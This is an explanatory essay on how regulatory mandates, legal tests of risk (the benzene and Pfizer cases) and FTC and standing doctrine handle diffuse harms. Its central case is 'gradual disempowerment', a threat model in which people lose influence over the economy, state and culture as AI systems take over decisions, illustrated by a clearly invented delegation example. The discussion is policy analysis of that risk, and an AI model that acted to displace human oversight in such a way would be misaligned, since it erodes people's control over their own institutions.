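# Regulatory mandates built around identifiable harms and regulated actors

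## What a regulatory mandate contains, and why a gradual loss of human influence is a hard test for it

A regulatory mandate is the legal text that sets out what a public body may regulate, for what purpose and with which powers. Food safety agencies, bank supervisors and data protection authorities all work under one. An agency acting outside its mandate has little more authority over a company than a private citizen has, so it cannot regulate a problem that the wording does not cover, even when everyone at the agency thinks the problem is serious.

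Most mandates assume that harm is a discrete event, such as a poisoning or a fraud, caused by a party, usually a company, that can be held responsible. This assumption fits diffuse harm badly, because diffuse harm builds up from many small acts, none of which causes it alone. Air pollution is a familiar example. A newer and more speculative one is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any takeover by machines.

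### The parts of a mandate

An ordinary food safety law begins with a purpose, which is to protect people who eat. An article from Competition Policy International describes the problems that regulators traditionally address as market failures: imperfect competition, poorly informed consumers, and harmful spillovers, which affect people outside a transaction. A purpose of this kind presupposes that someone can be harmed, so the idea of harm enters the mandate here, in general terms.

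Drafters then have to specify whom and what the law covers. A food law might apply to any business that makes or sells food, and regulate how the business prepares, stores and sells it. It would not cover a home cook with dinner guests or a restaurant's treatment of its waiters. Drafters must know in advance what kind of person or company will be held responsible, because they write that into the law years before anyone falls ill.

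Before the agency acts against a particular business, it must make a finding that establishes both the harmful event and the causal link, for instance that a batch of chicken carries salmonella and that the bacteria came from the business's plant. Some laws also require a threshold finding, a fact the agency must establish before it may regulate at all.

Regulators need access to what they regulate in order to gather evidence for their findings. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2023) lists the basic tools that US regulators have, which are on-site inspections, periodic disclosures, audits and record-keeping duties. An inspector can swab a kitchen, but a system whose inputs and outputs change all the time, and whose decisions are hard to explain, is much harder to inspect, and a static report on it may be out of date by the time it arrives.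 *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project at Georgetown University, adds that an agency that cannot examine how a company's algorithms work cannot build a case that would win at trial, and so cannot threaten a trial credibly enough to get a good settlement.

The duty is what the business must do, such as keep its cold store below a certain temperature, and the sanction is what follows if it does not. The responsible party matters most for the sanction, because someone has to pay or stop. In their 2026 paper, Cohen and colleagues find American enforcement weak even where the harm is plain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer protection and competition, cannot fine a firm for a first unfair or deceptive act. Agencies usually charge only the corporation. They rarely charge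 executives and almost never middle managers, although a manager may have turned a vague target, such as raising engagement by 10%, into a harmful design. Responsibility can therefore become hard to assign within a single company, even before other companies are involved.

Finally, a business that disagrees with the agency can ask a court to review whether the agency stayed within its mandate and had enough evidence, so judges test the harm and the causal link a second time. When judges insist on both, they do so partly to keep agencies from regulating on suspicion. But *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, a 2025 paper on the lessons of administrative law, points out that legislators or courts that intervene too often in technical decisions lose the benefit of having handed those decisions to specialists. Administrative law usually compromises by requiring the agency to follow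 procedures, which outsiders can check without mastering the subject.

The three premises usually hold, but not always. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, requires public companies to file regular financial reports whether or not any investor has lost money. Congress settled the question of harm in advance, so the agency doesn't need to prove harm for each company, though it still knows exactly which companies must file.

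In 1870 the United States had about 53,000 miles of railroad track and no federal railroad regulator. By 1887 the mileage had almost tripled, and Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the forerunner of the modern American agency. A shipper who objected to a railroad's rates could point to a specific bill and a specific company. Julie Cohen, the legal scholar who also led the two Georgetown papers, argued in *The Regulatory State in the Information Age* (2016) that regulatory models from the industrial economy face an existential challenge as economic life shifts toward information. She named three problems that had confounded those models: the power of platforms to link markets and set the terms of entry, an unmanageable amount of information, and what she called systemic threat, a nascent harm that is defined by probabilities and will materialise in the future, if at all.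 The term is related to "systemic risk", which finance law, platform law and AI law each define differently. An agency that waits for a harmful event has nothing to act on while a systemic threat grows.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that large institutions serve people as well as they do mainly because they have never been able to run without them. Deliberate steering, through votes, strikes and purchases, plays a smaller part. Labour has taken around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output, so an economy that neglected human wants would have had few workers or customers. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies needed living followers, which put some limit on the damage they could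 do before they died out with the communities that held them.

AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes the need for people to do it. A firm that keeps a person in every decision falls behind one that does not. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or keep their consent. The paper cites oil-funded "rentier states" as a precedent. In culture, AI systems could come to make, spread and select songs, news and arguments, while people make up a shrinking part of the audience.

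Kulveit and colleagues think the economy can shape the state, and the state can shape culture, just as easily as the state can rein in the economy or culture can rein in the state. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which brings further automation and more money. Remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people can pay their bills, but the state gains economic leverage over citizens who used to have it over the state. This loss of influence does not require any AI system to rebel or even malfunction. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the severe one, they cannot secure land, energy or food, and Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is possible.

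All this is a forecast, and the paper does not measure any loss of influence that has already happened. It proposes indicators that researchers might develop, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. It does not establish where the tipping points lie.

The main objection to scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence is that they include the feedback loops that speed up the loss but omit the ones that would slow it. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this omission makes society slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects mobilisation, conflict and shifts in attitude to change the course of events, as they have with earlier technologies.

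Kulveit and his co-authors ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and answer "not necessarily", since pressure in one domain undermines resistance in the others. That answers only part of the objection, because their account still gives resistance little independent force. But the objection concerns how likely the overall loss of influence is, and it is less reassuring for a regulator than it may seem, because regulation is one of the main forms of organised resistance and an agency needs a mandate that lets it take part.

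### Structural risk and societal harm

Gradual disempowerment is hard for a mandate to address because of how it happens and who suffers it. The standard distinction on the first point comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which observed that discussions of AI risk had mostly sorted dangers into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. A forged video in an election campaign is misuse, and a self-driving car that misreads the road is an accident. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and therefore to a culprit or a faulty product.

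Structural risk arises when a technology changes the situation in which people act, so that competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railway system before the First World War. On one well-known but contested account, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and so helped bring about a war that few of them wanted. The trains worked as their designers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that when risk is structural, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may explain more than whatever set off the snow.

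The categories overlap in practice. When an Uber test car killed a person in 2018, early commentary blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would compare badly with competitors' cars and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. A regulator could still deal with that case, because the structural pressure led to one crash involving one company. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

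Gradual loss of control is at the far end of this range. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as a risk with many agents and no single defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to happen downstream, in how society adapts to AI and meets people's economic needs.

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes three kinds of harm by who suffers them, using the example of a biased facial recognition system. A person of colour whom the system treats unfairly suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across everyone in the group whom the system scans. Societal harm is distinct from that sum. It damages the interest that everyone in a society, including people the system never scans, has in living in a country that treats its citizens equally.

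Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, claims that lawmakers thinking about AI attend mainly to individual harm, somewhat to collective harm and too little to societal harm. EU law, as she describes it, relied largely on people bringing their own cases. To do so, they have to know that a system has wronged them, think the wrong serious enough to justify a lawsuit, and not have already consented to it with a click. Societal harm is also harder to trace because it tends to appear long after the conduct that caused it. It usually results from conduct repeated across many users, and it involves the people who build the components, the staff of the organisation that deploys the system, and the network of organisations that deploy similar ones, so there may be no single problematic cause.

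This habit of thought predates AI, and *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) traces it to a Western view of harm as something a particular action does to an individual at a particular moment. That view is nearly the same as the three premises. Smuha looks to environmental law for a solution because it has public standards, impact assessments and monitoring agencies, and lets members of the public challenge some decisions without showing personal harm. She concedes that an oil spill is easier to measure than damage to the rule of law.

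She was writing before the EU adopted its AI Act, but *Collective Societal Risks*, a more recent analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reports that the gap remains. Heidi Lund, a trade policy adviser there, ranks the EU's rules among the most advanced in the world. Lund says they deal with technical risks, illegal content and individual harm but miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

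### The delegation example

This example and its numbers are invented. A country has 400 public bodies and 50,000 firms, including banks, newspapers and a few large online platforms. Five companies supply nearly all the AI models in use. A "decision" here means a recurring kind of decision, such as which homes to inspect, who gets a loan, or which story leads the front page. Every year, each public body hands three of these decisions to an AI system, and each firm hands over two. After ten years, government has handed over 12,000 decisions and business 1,000,000, for a total of 1,012,000.

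Each system is lawful and useful. The housing inspectorate finds more dangerous boilers on the same budget, and a bank makes fewer bad loans and can lend more cheaply. An official or manager always keeps the formal right to overrule the system. Staff do so in 8% of cases in the first year but in only 0.2% by the tenth, partly because the systems have improved and partly because the people who could tell when a system was wrong have retired.

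Then a new government wins an election on a promise to bring jobs and credit back to a poor region. Parliament passes the law, and the agencies' systems apply it exactly as written. Within days the lending, hiring and pricing systems of thousands of firms adjust to the new rules, again lawfully, and jobs and credit return roughly to where they were. Ministers ask for a better plan, but the remaining staff can draft one only by consulting the same systems. The next government fares no better. People continue to vote, sign and appeal, but the outcome does not change. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state of this kind, in which humans keep their votes and formal authority while actual power has moved to optimisation processes that are indifferent to whether humans take part. The example stipulates that ending, and Jedlička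 doubts that a real country would reach it.

A regulator with an ordinary mandate would look for a harmful event in this case and find over a million events on file, nearly all of them small improvements. The problem is a condition of the country as a whole, and it has no date; nobody could say why people lost their influence in year seven and not in year six. The case therefore fails first on the premise that there is an identifiable harmful event. The other two premises then cannot be applied, because there is no event for a party to answer for or for an act to have caused.

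If the legislature fixed this by declaring the loss of effective human control a harm in its own right, a regulator still could not show that any one firm caused it under the usual test. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Without any one firm's 20 hand-overs, 1,011,980 would remain and the government's promise would still fail. Under a looser contribution test, it is enough that a source adds to a harm, even if it would not cause the harm alone. That would establish causation, but it would do so for all 50,400 bodies and firms at once, including the inspectorate that found the boilers.

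The requirement for a responsible party is somewhat easier to meet. The regulator can name everyone involved, including the five suppliers whose models lie behind most of the hand-overs. But it cannot show that any of the five did wrong. Each sold a product that worked, and an order against one would send its customers to the other four. A mandate could place duties on all five because of their size or importance, without accusing them of anything. Its drafters would still have to decide what the five must do differently, and in this example there is no faulty product to fix.

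## How much proof of risk courts require: benzene in the United States and animal-feed antibiotics in the EU

A regulator may have to prove that a risk is worth regulating before it can make a company change anything. How much proof it needs depends on the law and how judges interpret it. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a strict limit on benzene in workplace air because the agency had not shown that exposure at the existing limit was dangerous. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although nobody had proved that the practice harmed people.

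### The benzene ruling

Benzene, a liquid used in motor fuel, solvents and pesticides, can cause leukaemia. In the 1970s more than a million Americans breathed low levels of it at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, adopted a limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) in 1971 and cut it to 1 ppm in 1978.

OSHA had good evidence that benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but very little about its effects at 10 ppm. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been normal. The three had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm of benzene, but all had probably handled other suspect chemicals. Lacking better evidence, OSHA applied a general policy on carcinogens. It assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and then set the limit as low as the affected industries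 could bear. When it proposed the rule, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

An industry witness calculated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected the figure, saying nobody could quantify the benefit precisely. It estimated that the rule would lower the exposure of 35,000 workers and cost $266 million for equipment, around $200 million to run in the first year and $34 million a year after that.

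Five of the nine justices voted against the rule in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), but they disagreed on why. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group on the winning side. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces, so Stevens reasoned that OSHA first had to find that workplaces were unsafe. Some risk was not enough, he reasoned, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the 10 ppm limit, and it had to find that a change in practices would reduce that risk.

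Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be a significant risk. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant and act on it. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

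The comparison is imperfect because the water example concerns a single drink and the petrol example concerns regular exposure. Four drinks a day for 70 years is about 100,000 drinks. If each carries a one-in-a-billion risk, the lifetime risk is about one in 10,000, which is much closer to the petrol figure. A regulator that judged each drink separately would miss this accumulated risk, and the same mistake is easy to make with any diffuse harm. The workplace safety statute avoids it by requiring OSHA to consider regular exposure over a whole working life.

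The plurality allowed OSHA to act without certainty. OSHA could rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it did not have to calculate an exact probability. It could also set a limit of, for example, 5 ppm, require medical tests for workers exposed to less, and use the results to justify a tighter limit later. But it could not make industry prove that benzene was safe.

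Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, answered that scientists could not yet tell whether the risk at low exposures was large or small, and that the plurality made workers bear the uncertainty. Justice Lewis Powell voted against the rule but agreed with the dissenters that OSHA may find a risk significant based on the weight of expert opinion if no known method can produce a reasonable estimate. A majority of the Court therefore accepted that an agency may sometimes regulate a risk it cannot quantify.

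### The 1987 limit

In *Benzene* (1987), OSHA made the finding that the plurality had asked for and restored the limit of 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day, with a separate limit of 5 ppm for short periods. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article by a former safety director of the United Auto Workers union, OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm. That is ten times the risk in Stevens's petrol example, so the agency could easily call the higher risk at 10 ppm significant.

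The science had also improved since 1978, when OSHA thought it impossible to draw a dose-response curve, which shows how the rate of disease rises with exposure. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, supplied much of that curve by estimating each worker's total exposure and comparing leukaemia deaths with the number expected. It measured exposure in ppm-years, so a worker who breathed 10 ppm for 45 years would accumulate 450. Leukaemia deaths were close to normal below 40 ppm-years, about three times the expected number between 40 and 199, 12 times in the next band and 66 times in the highest. A working life at the old limit falls in the highest band, while one at the new limit adds up to 45 ppm-years, just inside the second-lowest band.

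Waiting for this evidence prolonged workers' exposure to higher levels of benzene. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths. The Court is not responsible for all of these deaths, since its ruling did not require OSHA to take seven years. But they are the sort of deaths Marshall had in mind, and no one can identify most of the victims, because leukaemia also occurs in people who never worked with benzene.

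Later rules show how the test works when good data exist. OSHA (2006) estimated that 45 years of exposure at the old limit for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, would produce 100 to 350 extra lung cancers per 1,000 workers. It cut the limit by about 90% and compared the remaining risk with the rate of fatal injuries in other industries, to show that it was not regulating hazards found in almost any job. The agency doesn't have to show significant risk again for every detail of a standard. OSHA's *Benzene* (2025), a proposal on respirators, relied on the 1987 finding and argued only that the changes were reasonably related to the standard's purpose.

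### Why judges ask for proof

The requirement to name a harm, connect it to a cause and identify who must act protects the public, not just industry, from government agencies. Marshall, however, saw the benzene ruling more or less as a favour to industry.

One reason is that an agency's power comes from Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make law, and when it leaves choices to an agency it must supply a principle to guide them. Justice William Rehnquist, in a separate opinion that no other justice joined, thought the safety statute failed this test. It required OSHA to protect every worker "to the extent feasible", which he thought left open how much money a life was worth. He thought Congress had avoided that choice because it was politically difficult. In his view, elected representatives should make the hard choices and leave only the details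 to officials. He would have struck down the requirement as applied to any substance whose safe level was unknown or unachievable.

Stevens did not go that far, but he had the same worry. Industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and OSHA's approach would have let the agency impose enormous costs over any of them for little visible benefit. Stevens thought a grant of power that broad might be unconstitutional, so he preferred to read the statute more narrowly. Opponents of US climate rules were using nondelegation arguments again in 2026.

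A rule against a specific harm also gives firms fair notice of what the law requires. An employer can measure the benzene in a workshop and know before an inspection whether it is within the limit. A firm with a legal duty not to "weaken society's control over its future" would learn what the duty meant only when the agency punished someone for breaching it. Until then, careful firms would avoid useful activities that the agency might have allowed, and reckless firms would risk breaching the duty.

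Courts also need reasons they can check. Judges know less about leukaemia than OSHA does, but they can see whether OSHA asked the right question and whether its evidence supports the answer. Powell complained that the agency had announced that the costs were justified without explaining how it had weighed them. Rehnquist thought a standard as loose as feasibility made meaningful review impossible. If a court cannot say what would count as a mistake, the agency will win every appeal.

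Powell would also have barred rules whose costs were wholly out of proportion to their benefits, partly because money that firms spend on a tiny risk cannot go toward reducing a larger one. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question a year later, in a case about cotton dust, and upheld a standard that OSHA had issued without weighing costs against benefits. For workplace toxins, the significant-risk finding is therefore the main protection against expensive rules with trivial benefits. Financial regulators have faced stricter demands to justify the costs of their rules.

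These arguments are stronger when the harm is a loss of human influence. Almost every change in an economy shifts influence from some people to others. An agency with a mandate to prevent "loss of human influence" would have to decide which shifts matter, and it could use that discretion against a newspaper that criticised the government or a company that had backed an opposition party. Voters could not tell from the statute what they had authorised. Companies would move their lobbying from the legislature to the agency, where fewer people watch. If the agency relied on AI systems to detect the loss, as a busy agency might, citizens would have even less say in the decision. The mandate would reduce the popular control it was meant to preserve, and the law would give nobody clear grounds to object.

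Rehnquist's argument is strong against an open-ended mandate but weaker against one that defines a diffuse harm and says how to measure it. He objected to Congress avoiding a choice, and he accepted that Congress could make that choice explicitly. Neither his argument nor the benzene test requires a harmful event on a particular date. Under the benzene test, OSHA can act on a probability of future deaths without naming a victim. The test requires a measured risk instead, and it may not be possible to measure the risk of other diffuse harms.

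### Virginiamycin and the precautionary principle

EU law can require less measurement of risk. Farmers used to add low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, spread to people and make related medicines useless. Denmark banned one of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, for this reason, although the Danish veterinary laboratory acknowledged that the country's doctors did not yet use drugs of that class and that there was no acute threat.

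In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and it thought a full risk assessment impossible without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted further evidence of transfer from an experiment on live rats, but the committee dismissed it as adding nothing new. In December the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on legislation, nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as growth promoters. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued. The US Center for Veterinary Medicine did not announce a plan for a quantitative risk assessment of the drug until April 2000.

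Pfizer lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, relied on the precautionary principle, which allows public authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have settled whether it is real. *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), Segnana's commentary on the judgment, explains that the EU institutions did not have to prove that resistance would spread to people or how serious the effects would be. They also did not have to wait for more research.

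The authorities still had to obtain a scientific risk assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allowed, from independent experts working transparently, and they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. According to the court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), they also may not demand "zero risk". Scientists assess the risk, and politicians with a democratic mandate decide how much risk society should accept. Politicians may reject the scientists' advice, but Segnana notes that their reasons must then be of at least the same scientific quality as the advice.

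Resistance is almost irreversible, which helped the Council because waiting for proof could have meant waiting until the medicines no longer worked. The court also allowed the Council to regulate antibiotics by class. It accepted the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, even though the Council had not asked the committee about it, because research on related drugs already existed. Nobody had to trace a resistant infection to a particular farm in either case.

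How strict the remaining requirements are is debatable. The court insisted that the institutions should normally consult their scientific committee, but excused them from getting a proper opinion on the rat experiment because they already knew enough to judge it. Segnana defends this balance because scientists have no special authority to decide which risks a society should take. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats the principle as a limit on the institutions' discretion as well as a source of it. OSHA's 1978 rule might have survived under the EU approach, because the link between benzene and leukaemia was much more than conjecture. But its policy of pushing exposure as low as industry could bear would have looked uncomfortably close to demanding zero risk.

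### The delegation example

To pass the benzene test, the regulator in the delegation example would have to measure exposure, harm and the relation between them. Exposure would be the easiest to measure, by counting the decisions that each body has handed to AI and how often staff overrule the systems. A fall in overrulings would not prove harm, because the systems also improved. To measure harm, the regulator could check whether each law meant to change who gets jobs, credit or housing had moved that outcome after two years. Suppose such laws worked 60% of the time in the sectors that had delegated little and 15% in those that had delegated most. That would be a rough dose-response curve, although a court might fairly object that the sectors differed in other ways. The regulator would also have to show that taking decisions back from AI would help. The greater problem is that the evidence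 could come too late. OSHA could learn about low exposures from workers who had already suffered high ones, but no country has been through high delegation. The figures might therefore become convincing only around year ten, when the remaining staff could no longer draft a remedy without the systems.

The *Pfizer* test would let the regulator act earlier. Independent experts could plant errors in the systems' recommendations and record how many the staff catch. They could also switch the systems off for a week in a few agencies to see what people can still do, and estimate how long training replacements would take. If skills were vanishing and would take a decade to rebuild, the loss would be hard to reverse, like antibiotic resistance. The forecast by Kulveit and colleagues would probably not be enough without such evidence. Even with it, the regulator would have no single product to withdraw,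 so it might instead restrict a class of uses, such as decisions that no remaining staff member could make unaided. But the benzene limit and the antibiotic ban both protected health, so a legislature would first have to decide that citizens' influence over outcomes deserves protection too.

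## Proof of individual injury in US law: the FTC's unfairness test and Murthy v. Missouri

Compared with the benzene test, other parts of American law tie action more closely to people who have been hurt or soon will be. The FTC may stop a business practice as unfair only if the practice injures consumers or is likely to. A private person who sues in federal court must show an injury of their own.

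### The unfairness test

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it gave the agency power over unfair methods of competition, and in 1938 it extended that power to unfair acts or practices that harm consumers. It left "unfair" undefined because it thought a complete list of unfair practices was impossible. In 1964 the FTC announced that, in judging unfairness, it would consider whether a practice caused substantial injury, offended public policy, or was immoral, unethical or unscrupulous.

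In 1978 the FTC used the moral criterion to try to ban all advertising directed at children. Congress retaliated by withholding the agency's funding, which shut it down for several days. *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), an Eleventh Circuit ruling on data security, recounts that the FTC dropped the moral criterion in a 1980 letter to two senators and set out a stricter test for injury. Congress later put that test into section 5(n) of the FTC Act.

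The FTC must first show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. Injury usually means lost money or a danger to health. In its 1980 statement, the FTC accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a company that wrongly takes a dollar from each of a million customers cannot defend itself by arguing that each loss was small. Because likely injury is enough, the agency can act before anyone is harmed, but not on speculation. The EU's ban on manipulative AI has a similar threshold.

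The injury must also be one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. Patients, for example, cannot avoid injury from a flaw in a laboratory's computer network, because they have no way to inspect it. The practice's benefits to consumers or competition must also not outweigh the injury. The FTC may cite established public policy as supporting evidence, but it can no longer make policy the main reason for calling a practice unfair.

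These limits stop commissioners from outlawing whatever they dislike, but for a time they also held back other uses of the unfairness power. Howard Beales, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, said in a 2003 speech that the agency had almost entirely avoided using the power in the 1990s.

The unfairness test can cover some diffuse harm, since the FTC may add up small losses across many people. But the FTC has to attribute the practice causing those losses to a company, and the losses have to fall on people as consumers.

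### An order against a whole security programme

LabMD was a small company that tested medical samples for cancer. In 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager's shared folder later held a file with the names, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people, and anyone on a network of two to five million users could download it. The security firm Tiversa did so in 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its help. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

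The FTC's 2013 complaint listed failures across LabMD, including poor training, outdated operating systems and weak access controls, although it could have been based on LimeWire alone. The agency argued that "taken together" these failures amounted to unreasonable security. The administrative law judge who first heard the case dismissed it because the agency had not proved that the failures injured anyone or were likely to. The commissioners overruled the judge in 2016, finding that the disclosure was itself a privacy injury and that leaving the file exposed was likely to cause more. They ordered LabMD, which had already stopped operating, to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme for at least 20 years.

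The Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD's conduct had been unfair, but struck down the order because it did not tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. The judges imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order, with its expert testifying that a reasonable programme needs some extra measure and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagreeing. A judge could not use the order to decide which expert was right, although a violation could cost the company up to $41,484 a day. If the judge sided with the FTC anyway, the agency could return with more demands until the judge was in effect helping to run the business. By contrast, an order to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce.

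This is the fair-notice argument from the benzene case, and it is a good one. But the FTC's description of LabMD was also plausible. If poor training, loose controls and missing checks together exposed the file, an order about one program leaves most of the weakness in place. Orders also matter more to the FTC than to many other agencies, because the FTC usually needs one before it can seek a penalty.

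The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and the FTC has since written more detailed security orders. It can do that because specialists broadly agree on what good data security involves. An agency trying to stop companies from relying too heavily on AI would find it harder to write such detailed orders.

### Rytr and the missing injury

Rytr sells an AI writing service that included a tool for generating reviews and testimonials. On 25 September 2024 the FTC published a complaint against the company. On 16 December it approved a consent order (a binding settlement reached without a trial) that banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews.

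The FTC's majority at the time thought Rytr's tool was made for fraud. A user could type in very little and get a detailed review that sounded like a real customer's, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' analysis *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the complaint described the tool's likely only use as helping people deceive customers with fake reviews. The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the means of deception and, separately, with an unfair practice.

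Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, because people can use any of them to produce a false advertisement. He added that a review generator had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to edit. Both dissenters objected that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew its customers were breaking the law, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

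The dissenting view prevailed a year later. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC was to review its past orders and drop those that unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson now chaired the agency, and he and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only sitting members of the five-seat commission (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). On 22 December 2025, they set the Rytr order aside with the company's consent. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they wrote that the complaint had not adequately alleged that the service "causes or is likely to cause any injury to consumers, much less substantial injury". They added that the old majority had offered no evidence for its claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use.

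The missing allegation about publication is a serious gap, because a fake review deceives nobody until it is posted. But section 5(n) covers likely as well as actual injury, and it is hard to think of many honest reasons for one customer to generate thousands of reviews. The FTC could have tried to trace some of them to a shopping site. That would have taken time and produced evidence about only a few false reviews, while the majority's real concern was that easily produced fakes would make reviews in general less trustworthy, a harm to which any single fake contributes little.

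The statute did not change between the two decisions, so how much proof of likely injury the FTC requires depends partly on who sits on the commission.

### The power to ask questions

The FTC does not need to show an injury to investigate. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business and conduct without alleging that they have done anything wrong. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a dispute over such reports, the Supreme Court wrote that an agency may investigate just because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law.

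In September 2025 the FTC used this power to study AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or confidant. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from users' engagement and what they tell parents about the risks. Section 6(b) let the FTC start by finding out what the companies knew, without first showing that a practice had injured a child or was likely to, as a section 5 case would have required.

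Such a study can lead to a public report, advice to Congress or a lawsuit, but it cannot make a company change its product. It can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff's report in September 2024. Studies usually cover only a few firms, partly because an agency needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more. The power to order a study is also easy to abuse because it requires no evidence of harm. The government can target a company that has annoyed it, and the company must pay lawyers to answer even if the agency never brings a case.

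### Who may sue in federal court

People who think the FTC is doing too little can try to sue a company themselves if a statute allows it. But the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court has interpreted to require that plaintiffs have standing. A plaintiff must have a concrete, personal injury that has already happened or is imminent. The injury must be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a court must be able to remedy it.

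The rule removed most of the plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and flagged people who merely shared a name with someone on it. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued under a federal law that requires accurate credit reporting, on behalf of 8,185 people. The law firm Pierce Atwood's summary, *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*, notes that TransUnion had sent misleading reports to other businesses about only 1,853 of them.

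The Court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 could seek damages for the false flags. The other 6,332 had the same error in their files, but no lender or dealer had seen it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared such a file to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that TransUnion had wronged all of them. Justice Elena Kagan, also dissenting, objected that Congress had expressly allowed these people to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reported her further objection that the Court had never before turned away such a group on constitutional grounds.

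The majority based its decision on the separation of powers. Judges are not elected, and they settle disputes between particular parties. If anyone could sue over any breach of the law, courts would end up supervising the whole government, and private plaintiffs would decide which laws to enforce and how strictly. Those decisions belong to officials who answer to an elected president. A personal stake also gives the plaintiff a reason to bring good evidence.

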